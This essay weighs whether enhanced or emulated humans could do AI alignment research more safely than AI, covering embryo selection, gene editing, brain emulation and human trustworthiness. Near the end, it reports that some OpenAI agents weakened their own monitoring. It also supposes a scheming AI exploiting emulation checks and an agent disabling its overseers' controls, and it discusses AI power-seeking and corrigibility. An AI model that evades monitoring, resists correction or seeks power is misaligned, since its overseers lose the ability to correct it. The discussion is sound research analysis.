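Yudkowsky and Soares propose halting AI development, then enhancing people and leaving alignment to them. Carlsmith calls this plan "pause and enhance", and it works only in that order. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement could not save anyone from an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers could not win a race against the AI industry. The work would take many such researchers years or decades. They add that people who dislike the idea of enhancement can still support the halt.

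MIRI's 2024 strategy sets no length for the halt, which would last until people understand AI far better than they do now. If gaining that understanding takes enhanced researchers, the length depends on how soon they can be ready, and Yudkowsky and Soares are vague about this. They have heard from biotechnology researchers about promising near-term approaches, but consider it very uncertain whether the plan would work.

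Proponents of intelligence enhancement hope for people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey from October 2024, sets a goal of seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so the goal is an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that by chance, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

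### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and some parents already use genetic tests to choose among them. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The clinic then implants the embryo with the best score.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated what this could do for intelligence in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They simulated ten million couples, and *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) gives their main result: the best of ten embryos would have an IQ 11.5 points higher, on average, than one picked at random. A short formula produces the same number:

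*gain = e(n) × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)*

Here *e(n)* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is above the average, and *R²* is the share of people's differences in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves *R²* because siblings differ genetically about half as much as strangers. Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions amount to an *R²* of 50%, far above what today's scores achieve.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score predicts 50% | Gain at 14% | Gain at 4.9% |
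|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

The lower percentages come from a critical article, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which finds that scores explain 4.9% of the variation in IQ within families and could explain 14% at most. Scores explain more of the variation among unrelated people, partly because clever parents often give their children books and good schools as well as genes, and a score based on unrelated people wrongly counts the effects of both as genetic. One couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. Couples also tend to resemble each other, which can reduce the variation among their embryos.

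Even supporters of genetic enhancement don't expect much from embryo selection. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for gene editing instead, expects about 6 points from ten embryos and 10.5 from a hundred, close to the 14% column. According to *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*, a typical IVF cycle yields only four or five viable embryos, so the realistic gain is about 3 to 5 points. Some embryos also fail to survive freezing or to implant. When the independent researcher Gwern Branwen allowed for such losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using the scores available in 2016, the gain fell below 1 point. He reports that the first child selected on several traits was born in 2020, so it is too early to know how such children will do as adults.

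Gains of this size would add to the number of very clever people without producing anyone cleverer than today's best. More than a million IVF babies are born each year. If all of them gained five points, about 120 would have an IQ above 160 instead of about 30, assuming that IQ follows a bell curve that far out. On the same assumption, about 250,000 people alive today already have an IQ above 160. If one in a thousand of them took up alignment research, the field would gain more people at that level than two years of embryo selection for all IVF births would add, and it would not have to wait for them to grow up.

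### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Larger gains need many rounds of selection, which would take centuries at one round per human generation. Iterated embryo selection would be faster because the rounds would happen in a lab. Scientists would pick the embryos with the best genetic scores, turn their cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would take under three years. If every round gained as much as the first, the total gain would be 58 IQ points with a score that explains 50% of the variance in IQ, and 31 points with one that explains 14%. Later rounds would gain less because selection reduces the genetic variation among the embryos.

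Shulman described the technique in 2009. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) said that, apart from brain emulation, it might be the only enhancement powerful enough to shift the odds of getting safe AI first, but MIRI could not tell in which direction. A cleverer population might be wiser, but it might also build dangerous AI sooner, since that work is easier to divide among many people than safety work is. A halt on AI development would remove most of this worry while it lasted.

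*Overview* favours related methods that select among chromosomes or rounds of cell division. For roughly $100,000 and in a few months, one of them might produce a genome with a polygenic score ten standard deviations above average. If the score explains a ninth of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ is a third, so the child would gain about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If it explains only 4.9%, the correlation is 0.22 and the gain is 33 points. With a 50-point gain, a child of average parents would have an IQ of about 150, and over three million people already have an IQ that high. A child could reach 205 only if the parents' genes were already exceptional.

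None of this works reliably with human cells yet. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks that help determine which genes an embryo uses, and scientists do not fully understand how to reproduce them. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a forecast of 2033 for the first birth from sperm or eggs made from stem cells. Branwen expected repeated selection to take more than ten years to develop, possibly decades, and warned that nobody knows what such extreme scores would do to a person. A child born in 2035 would be 22 in 2057. Parents may also not want to use these methods, since surveys have found that 13% to 28% of people approve of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that IVF was about as unpopular until the first healthy IVF baby was born in 1978.

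### Editing genes

Gene editing would write the desired variants into an embryo, so the gain would no longer depend on having many embryos. Advocates hope for 20 to 80 IQ points. Selection can use any variant correlated with higher IQ, but editing helps only if the variant causes it, and neighbouring variants are hard to tell apart because people usually inherit them together. Each variant also adds so little that a large gain would take hundreds of edits, any of which could damage the DNA elsewhere. The known gene-edited children, the first of whom were born in China in 2018, had a single gene edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Even if editing for intelligence were ready in 2032, the first edited researchers would not start work until the mid-2050s.

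Editing genes in the brains of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and it could be done for people who already work on alignment. *Overview* puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls this optimistic. The gain would be limited because many of the relevant genes act in childhood and the edits would not reach every cell. Still, a researcher who started three standard deviations above average and gained two would reach a level found in about one person in 3.5 million. Doctors have used gene editing to treat diseases of the blood and liver, but the brain is much harder to reach, and no published trial has tried to raise intelligence. New treatments commonly take ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients, so the late 2030s would be an early date for this one.

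### Drugs and brain implants

Existing drugs do little for healthy people. According to the notes to *SRG 4*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Branwen would not be surprised if creatine, a cheap food supplement, added three IQ points. Treating iodine deficiency may add three or four, but it helps deprived children, not working researchers. A more ambitious idea is to find signalling molecules that give adults back a child's ability to learn, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

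Weak methods are also hard to test. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that the main difficulty is having a good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. A drug that makes people more alert for an afternoon might raise their test scores without making them better at a problem that takes five years.

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain or send signals into it, usually through electrodes. They have restored lost abilities, for example by letting paralysed people control robot arms, but Bostrom doubts that they will do much for healthy people. The surgery is risky, and eyes and ears already carry information into the brain so well that it would be hard for an implant to do better. The bottleneck is probably the brain's processing. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because every brain represents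 concepts in its own way.

*Overview* rates connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, within one head or between two people, as more promising. Nobody knows how to write a program that would help neurons think, but neurons may learn to use one another. Current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Going from 10,000 connections to a million takes nearly seven doublings, which would take about 20 years if the number doubled every three years, a rate invented for illustration.

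### Why the wait is so long

| Method | Estimated gain in IQ points | Shown in people by late 2026 | First researchers at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 3 to 5 from a typical IVF cycle | Children since 2020, still too young to judge | Early 2040s |
| Repeated selection | 30 to 50, perhaps more | Nothing | Late 2050s |
| Embryo editing | 20 to 80 hoped for | Edits to one gene, not for intelligence | Mid-2050s |
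| Adult gene editing | 30 to 45 at most | Treatments for other organs | Late 2030s |
| Drugs | A few | No large effect | Now |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Control of devices by paralysed people | 2040s |

The dates are rough guesses. They assume that nothing serious goes wrong and that people start research at about 22. They also leave out the research itself, so the halt would have to last longer:

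*total time = developing the method + producing the people + doing the research*

Carlsmith expects any enhancement of biological brains to need more than a decade of restraint. A decade looks far too short for methods that start with embryos, since the children need two decades to grow up. If developing the method took 10 years, growing up took 22 and the research took 10, the total would be 42 years.

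AI could help with development, for instance by analysing genomes or planning experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares are open to using AI built narrowly for biotechnology. But if AI made development ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 42 years to 33. Children would still grow up at the usual speed. The enhanced researchers would still think at the speed of a biological brain, and at first there would be few of them. Even the development stage includes safety trials that have to run for years to detect harms that appear slowly. AI could also help with the alignment research itself, but the strategy is meant to avoid that.

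Gene editing in adults avoids the wait for children to grow up. It would take 23 years, with 12 for development, one for treatment and 10 for research, and AI could shorten a larger share of that time than it could for methods that require that wait. If a halt is likely to last 20 or 30 years at most, adult methods therefore deserve more attention than their smaller gains suggest. Their development can also begin before any halt, and each year of it completed by then would reduce by a year the time governments have to hold AI back.

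Carlsmith points out that enhanced people may eventually have to experiment on real AI systems. This is another problem for the halt, because someone would then have to decide which experiments are safe enough to allow, just as with unenhanced researchers.

### Would a higher test score mean better alignment research?

These estimates are all in IQ points because IQ is the trait geneticists have data on. IQ predicts achievement even at the top. The notes to *SRG 4* cite research finding that, among people in the top 1% in mathematical ability, those with higher scores still tend to be more successful at work. But the same notes leave open how IQ relates to philosophical ability or to avoiding catastrophic errors, which matter more for alignment.

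Selecting for one trait raises another only to the extent that the same genes affect both. If the genetic correlation between IQ and good judgement about unsolved problems were 0.5 (an invented figure), a gain of 3.3 standard deviations in IQ would raise judgement by about 1.7 standard deviations. If the correlation were 0.2, judgement would rise by only about 0.7. Geneticists could select for judgement directly, but first they would need a test of it and results from a very large number of people.

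Yudkowsky and Soares most want researchers to have one narrow trait, which is never expecting a plan to work when it won't. High intelligence does not guarantee this, since clever people are also good at finding arguments for what they already believe. Yudkowsky and Christiano are both very able, yet at least one of them must be wrong about alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this is why people need to go beyond the present human range. They may be right, but data from ordinary people can't show what happens beyond that range.

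The past rise in IQ scores is also a reason for caution. Average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which adds up to two standard deviations over a hundred years. Yet few people would say that the average person today thinks as well as someone in the top 2% did then. Better schooling and familiarity with tests may explain much of the rise, and a genetic gain in scores might reflect a larger improvement in thinking. It could also have drawbacks, since a simple change that made people cleverer without any would probably have evolved already. *Overview* replies that evolution selected for surviving children, and that a brain which needs more energy is no great burden to people with plenty of food.

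The best argument for intelligence is that it counts for more on problems like alignment, where people cannot learn from a failed first attempt. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, makes this argument and adds that judgement and wisdom, which some people value over cleverness, are difficult mental work too. This makes it likely that enhancement would help to some degree, but it doesn't show that 30 or 50 IQ points would be enough.

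Before trusting enhanced adults with superintelligence, supporters could give them the same tests as AI researchers, such as forecasting events and finding planted errors, and ask how sure they are of each answer. Well-calibrated confidence would be better evidence than an IQ score. But with the embryo methods, these results would take two decades, and if they were disappointing, a second attempt would take two more.

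### People working closely with AI

Better tools also let people do more, and Carlsmith counts external tools among the possible routes to enhanced human labour. One reader of his work proposed a separate category for teams of people and AI, sometimes called "centaurs", because each can make up for the other's weaknesses. A supporter of the same idea argues that, for a period, AI alone will be better than people alone but a team will be better than either, and that developers should make this period as long as possible.

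Such teams already exist, and AI has raised their output more than any available biological enhancement could. Anthropic's staff said that AI made them 12 times as fast. That may be a large overestimate, but no drug or implant makes anyone even twice as fast. It is much less clear whether AI improves researchers' judgement. *Overview* dismisses language models in one word as a way to produce geniuses. That seems too quick, since a model that reliably found the flaws in a researcher's argument would provide some of what Yudkowsky and Soares want from enhancement.

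A team of a person and an AI should count as human labour only while the person can tell good work from bad. Suppose an AI proposes ten experiments, and a researcher understands them all and picks two. If the AI is untrustworthy, she has a fair chance of noticing. But if she approves a proof she can't follow because a second AI recommends it, her good motives are no safeguard, and the team is no more trustworthy than its software. A team could move from the first situation to the second within a year, with the same people, by getting a better model.

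A separate category is therefore useful, though it may not last. In chess, people working with programs beat programs alone for some years, until the programs became so strong that people could add little. A sceptic in the same discussion also doubted that developers could prolong such a period much, because the surest way to make an AI more useful to people is to make it more capable in general, which also helps it to replace them. A halt on more capable models would prolong it. If researchers could keep the models they already had, teams of people and AIs could start work on the first day of the halt, decades before the first enhanced children were old enough to join them.

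## Would whole brain emulation change the picture?

Carlsmith distinguishes emulation from the biological methods because it would combine human motives with the speed and copying of AI labour. If one good alignment researcher agreed to be emulated, a thousand copies of her running at ten times human speed could do the 3,000 researcher-years of work in the earlier example in under four months, not counting any wait for experiments. Almost all the time would go into developing the technology, so the value of emulation depends on how long that takes.

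### From a brain to a running person

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the concept of whole brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap, which distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. This matters for alignment because a program that imitates a trustworthy person's answers need not share her motives.

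Making an emulation would take six steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix it chemically so that its fine structure stays in place. The process is destructive, so it has to wait until the person has died.
2. Scan it. They cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope.
3. Trace the wiring. Software lines up the images and follows each nerve cell, or neuron, through them to find its connections, called synapses. People correct the mistakes. The finished map is a connectome.
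4. Work out how each cell and synapse behaves. In small animals, researchers can measure much of this in the living brain. In a person, they would have to infer most of it from structure and chemistry.
5. Run the model. It needs simulated senses and some kind of body, because a brain cut off from both may not stay stable.
6. Check that the result is the same person.

For the last step, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any deviation smaller than the variation between repeated trials in the same brain. Researchers are starting to run tests of this kind on fish. The ZAPBench benchmark gives a model ten seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and scores its forecast of the next 30 seconds. But Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording a whole human brain cell by cell will never be feasible.

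People would therefore have to judge a human emulation mainly by its behaviour. They could still apply a noise limit by having a volunteer answer the same questions on several days before her death. Her emulation would pass only if its answers differed from hers no more than her own answers varied from day to day. This test would catch gross failures, but it could miss a change in motives that the questions did not reveal.

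### What researchers had achieved by late 2026

Nobody has emulated any animal yet. Zanichelli and colleagues compared progress in five species in September 2025:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten maps | About half the neurons | Simple crawling |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Holding position in a current |
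| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Most of the brain, but not cell by cell | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons | Responses of cells in parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Thousands of neurons at best | Large-scale activity only |

The worm shows that a map of a brain does not guarantee a working emulation. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, and a project called OpenWorm has been building a digital worm since 2011. OpenWorm's model can crawl, but it cannot learn or find its way by smell or temperature. A newer model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the neurons in detail and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow progress largely to immature tools for recording living worms and to data scattered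 among many laboratories. If they are right, a well-funded project could do much better.

The most encouraging result comes from flies. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues modelled about 127,400 fly neurons with over 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one number, which set the strength of all the synapses. Activating the model's sugar-tasting cells also activated the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model's predictions matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons, so the wiring alone explains much of how these feeding and grooming circuits behave. But feeding and grooming are well-studied reflexes, and the model's neurons stay inactive until stimulated.

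In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems made a larger claim, that it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". According to The Transmitter, Eon assembled it from three published datasets and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to help join them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model seemed to have no spinal cord to control the body. It also asks whether the model showed the pattern of activity that flies are known to use to keep track of their heading.

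Part of that gap has since closed. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and their partners. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of its vision. In other demonstrations, a flexible learned program produced most of the behaviour, and the connectome was irrelevant.

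Realistic behaviour is poor evidence that a model works like an animal's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a deliberately absurd experiment in which he and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn signals from the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the result walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. The makers of a human emulation could be misled in the same way. If they filled the gaps in a scan with an artificial network and trained it until its answers sounded like the dead researcher's, the result would be partly a person and partly an ordinary AI trained to please its judges, so nobody could assume that it had the researcher's motives.

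Researchers have mapped only fragments of mouse and human brains. The largest mouse map covers a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of around 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Software found some 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of them in the first release.

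### What the wiring does not show

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Mineault notes that it leaves out details such as how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers have to guess these values, copy them from other studies or adjust them until the model behaves correctly. Adjustment is risky because quite different values can produce similar activity, so a model may match every recording so far and still respond wrongly to something new.

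Neurons also communicate outside the wiring. In one experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers stimulated worm neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. The worm has over 300 such chemicals, called neuropeptides, and no simulation of the worm includes them. In people, the neuropeptide oxytocin influences how mothers bond with newborns. An emulation without this chemistry might reason fairly well but not care about the same things as the original person.

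Successfully emulating a fly may also be weak evidence that emulating a person is feasible. Fly brains differ little between individuals, and their built-in wiring accounts for much of what flies do. Learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex, so a human emulation has to reproduce what a particular person has learned. It must also keep learning, which requires the rules by which synapses grow, weaken and disappear.

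Zanichelli and colleagues propose to solve these problems in small animals first. Researchers would record a fish's brain activity, stimulate its neurons, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same brain. With enough examples, they could learn to predict what a neuron does from its structure, test the predictions in mice, and eventually apply the method to a human brain, whose activity nobody can record in full. Expansion microscopy may help because it swells the tissue enough to make synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes, and it can label proteins that electron microscopes don't show.

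### People, money and computing power

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in neighbouring fields. The group working directly on emulation is about the size of the technical AI safety workforce and has many more things to build.

The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first worm project to about $100 in recent work on fish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $10 billion, the cost would have to fall to 12 cents per neuron. The earlier fall took about 40 years, so the cost halved roughly every five and a half years. At that rate, reaching 12 cents would take more than 50 years. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more complex than those of fish, so they probably cost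 more than $100 each to map. But AI could make costs fall much faster than they have so far.

Estimates of the computing power needed are hardly better than guesses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much detail matters. Colossus, a data centre built by the AI company xAI, had a theoretical peak of about 10^20 operations per second in its first form. It could run 100,000 people at normal speed if the lowest estimate is right, but running one person would take ten billion such data centres if the highest is right.

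Zanichelli and colleagues calculated two simpler cases. Even in the more detailed one, which divides every neuron into five parts, a cluster comparable to Colossus might be enough for one human brain. But neither case includes the slow chemical signals or the long-lasting changes in synapses, so the resulting mind could form no new memories and would be of little use as a researcher.

One team has simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics chips. The team estimated the connections from medical scans, which cannot show individual neurons, so the network did not reproduce any particular person's brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and one copy would fill the whole machine. It would have to run at least 3,250 times faster to match the AI researchers imagined earlier, who think 50 times as fast as people. Peak processing power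 has tripled every two years, and at that rate it would take about 15 years to grow that much. Links between chips have improved only 1.4 times every two years and would take about 48 years. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives could shorten this wait considerably, because most synapses are idle at any moment. The first emulation might still be slow and limited to a single copy, with cheap copies coming years later.

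### How far could AI shorten the wait?

AI already does most of the tracing. In 2018, people took about 11 hours to trace each neuron in a fly. With better software, they later needed only 19 minutes to correct the automatic tracing of one. Correcting a human neuron still took more than three and a half hours. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 150 million person-years, so a human connectome is infeasible unless AI does nearly all the correction. The prospects for this are good, since recent methods have cut key errors by a factor of ten or more, and a technique that gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins has made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. AI could also compress the images, write the simulation software and search for rules that connect structure with function.

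The physical work is harder to speed up. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take roughly 30,000 electron microscopes at present speeds. More money could shorten the scan, since twice as many microscopes would finish in half the time, but factories would have to build them and technicians would have to prepare the tissue. Researchers also need data from living animals. In one study, a model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict brain activity about 14 seconds ahead. The results imply that predicting two minutes ahead would take about 8,400 worms. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, because a method has to succeed in fish before it makes sense to test it in mice, and in mice before anyone risks a human brain on it.

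Amdahl's law shows how strongly the wait for emulation depends on this physical share. Suppose that emulation would take 30 years without AI, and that AI does its part of the work 50 times as fast as people. The wait falls to about 12 years if AI can speed up 60% of the work, and to about three and a half if it can speed up 90%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either the 30 years or the share, but they show why reasonable people disagree so widely about the date.

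Carlsmith supports careful work on emulation and would like AI to help with it, but he thinks it unwise to count on it. If powerful AI arrives soon and then improves quickly, he fears that any form of human enhancement will require too much restraint on AI development. He also worries that AI may automate capabilities research well before the rest of science. By the time AI could automate science in general, most of the time for alignment research might be gone, and the AI systems might be more likely to scheme. This worry applies strongly to emulation because it needs advances in biology, microscopy and computing. An alignment MVP only has to match the best people in one field, so it will probably arrive sooner than emulation.

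There are good reasons to be more hopeful. The volume of data that researchers can record from living brains has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The field is so small that a few thousand more people would transform it, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to attract very large investments. Carlsmith himself mentions the option of building a narrow "scientist AI" to help develop emulation. Much of the work on emulation would also be easier to check than alignment research. People can test whether software has traced a neuron correctly, or whether a model predicts what a living fish will do next, but they often can't test an argument about superintelligence. They could use AI for the measurable work and leave the hardest judgements to emulated people.

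This plan still depends on a final judgement about whether an emulation has kept the original person's motives, which is hard to measure. A scheming AI that helped build the emulation could exploit this weakness. The plan also needs time that only restraint can provide. By late 2026, AI agents were beating experienced people at alignment problems with a clear score, while nobody had emulated even a worm with 300 neurons. Without a long halt, AIs that are capable researchers will almost certainly arrive before human emulations.

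### Brain-inspired AI and a second transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised two objections to promoting emulation. One is that researchers may learn how brains solve problems before they can copy any particular brain, and could then build a brain-inspired, or "neuromorphic", AI. Such an AI might have much of a brain's ability without any person's motives. It might also be harder to analyse than an AI designed from first principles, because its builders would only partly understand the design they had borrowed.

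His other objection is that a faithful emulation would not remove the need to align AI. Somebody would eventually build AI more capable than the emulations, perhaps with their help, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. The emulations could make the second transition safer by doing alignment research, but they could also bring it forward by speeding up AI development. In the meantime, cheap copies of people might disrupt economies and governments.

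Some arithmetic shows how much safer emulations would have to make the later transition. Let *d* be the risk of disaster if humanity goes directly to superintelligent AI, *e* the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *s* the risk from AI after that. Let *n* be the chance that work on emulation produces brain-inspired AI first, and *b* the risk if it does. Promoting emulation reduces the total risk only when

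*n × b + (1 − n) × [1 − (1 − e) × (1 − s)] < d*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going directly to AI carries a 30% risk and the arrival of emulations a 10% risk. If brain-inspired AI never came first, emulations would have to reduce the later risk from AI from 30% to below 22% for this route to be safer overall. If there were an even chance of getting brain-inspired AI first, with a 40% risk, emulations would have to reduce the later risk to below 11%. Emulation could therefore be the safer route even though it adds a second transition. If emulations did years of sound alignment research before anyone built superintelligence, they might well reduce the risk enough, but the chance of getting brain-inspired AI first makes the required reduction considerably harder to achieve.

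That detour looks less likely to matter than it did in 2014. AI companies have since built very capable systems without copying the brain, so a discovery about the cortex would add a new kind of AI to a world that already has a dangerous kind. A long halt on AI would make the detour matter more, because emulation laboratories might then be among the few places still allowed to develop large brain-like models. They would also need data centres of the size that a halt is meant to restrict, and inspectors would have to distinguish a faithful copy of a person from a powerful AI that used the same circuits.

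One could reply to Bostrom that brain-inspired AI might be a welcome by-product. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some people hope for AI whose architecture resembles the brain, because it might be easier to align with human values. People have long experience of judging minds like their own, so an AI that learned and made mistakes as people do might surprise them less. Its faults might also resemble ones psychologists already study.

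But a brain's general design does not determine what its owner cares about, since the same design produces both kind and cruel people. A learning system modelled on the cortex would take many of its aims from its training, as present AI does. Engineers would also probably copy the brain's abilities before its social motives. They would have strong commercial reasons to copy the circuits that help an AI to see, plan and learn, and much less reason to copy the chemistry involved in affection or guilt. Researchers also understand that chemistry less well, and current models mostly leave it out. This order would be dangerous, because the AI might seem human enough to win people's trust without having the motives that would justify it.

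## Would enhanced or emulated people be more trustworthy than AI?

Enhancing people would probably take decades, so supporters of that path need a strong reason to wait. Their main reason is trust. They argue as follows:

1. Enhanced people start with human motives.
2. Human motives are close enough to what everyone else wants from the people who will align superintelligence.
3. Enhancement preserves those motives.

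Even if all three premises hold, AI might be as trustworthy as enhanced or emulated people, so the argument also needs a comparison between those people's motives and the motives developers can give an AI.

### Do enhanced people start with human motives?

Enhanced adults would almost certainly be more trustworthy than AI. A forty-year-old researcher who has gene therapy already has a character her colleagues know well. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weak "human alignment problem" would remain, because any group of people has conflicting incentives. They think it would be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic and gain intelligence only slowly.

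Altruism can't be observed in an embryo, so a programme that enhanced embryos would have to choose its researchers after they had grown up. Those it did not choose would be free to work elsewhere, and *HIA and X-risk part 1* discusses the worry that some of them would build dangerous AI. The worry is reasonable, since everyone now building AI has human motives too.

Still, most enhanced people would already have good motives towards others. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* looks for code that would give a brain-like AI such motives, and calls this an unsolved problem.

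### Are human motives good enough?

The same essay offers the optimistic argument that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if people can't, humanity is lost either way. This applies even better to enhanced people. But the argument is about humanity as a whole, in which billions of people keep one another in check, so it doesn't show that any one of them would do well with power over the rest.

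AI researchers expect a capable AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies about as strongly to human motives. A doctor who wants to cure cancer could also do more with unlimited money and authority. Carlsmith thinks we feel safe around other people largely because society limits what each of them can do. History doesn't show that people routinely turn down power they could easily take. People still admire George Washington for giving up command of his army in 1783, partly because so few victorious generals have done the same.

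Carlsmith calls these limits "option control", as opposed to "motivation control", which works on what someone wants. His example is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. In a simplified version of his framework, she steals if

*p × gain − (1 − p) × loss − scruples > 0*

where *p* is her chance of getting away with it and everything is measured against staying honest. Suppose that the money is worth 100 to her, getting caught would cost her 300, and her conscience counts for 20. She then stays honest as long as her chance of success is below 80%. If success were certain, only her conscience would hold her back, and it would have to count for at least 100. So a spotless record at a well-run company is weak evidence of what she would do if nobody could stop her. Carlsmith is glad that nobody asks people to be safe with unlimited power: "who among us is worthy of such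 trust?"

People's values also differ, and the differences could matter more as people gain power. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values could make the future worthless. If it did not mind boredom, for instance, it might repeat one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be happy with such a future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about ending suffering, agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it of life. Anyone who thinks small differences in values are fatal in an AI needs to explain why they are harmless between people.

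Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than a misaligned AI would, in part because they wouldn't kill everyone. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer human motives if somebody is going to end up with unchecked power, though a weaker reason to let anybody have that power.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer more practically that enhanced researchers would not need such power. They would only have to be clever enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, not become superintelligent themselves. This is persuasive for biological enhancement. Someone with an IQ of 190 still has one body, needs sleep and can be imprisoned, so the usual limits would mostly still work. Those limits would work much less well on an emulation that could copy itself.

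### Nice but not corrigible

AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith writes that humans may be reasonably nice by default but "aren't especially 'corrigible'". People resist death and brainwashing, and we don't usually blame them for it.

Even good motives can be a problem when a person is very powerful. Suppose an emulated researcher decides that her overseers are about to make a fatal mistake. She might disable their controls because she cares about humanity, and might even feel obliged to, but she could be wrong about the mistake. If an AI makes the same misjudgement, its developers can retrain it if it lets them. Present AI systems don't reliably do so, as the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring showed.

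Incorrigibility also has advantages. A person can refuse to help a company's owner take over a country, whereas a perfectly obedient AI would help whoever gives it instructions. The desirable degree of obedience therefore depends on who is in charge.

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can be safe without sharing human values. It has to follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, at least in the situations it actually encounters, but it doesn't have to want the right future. He compares it to image-recognition software, which is reliable enough for many uses even though it makes mistakes on trick pictures that would never fool a person. An AI with strange motives might be reliable in the same way.

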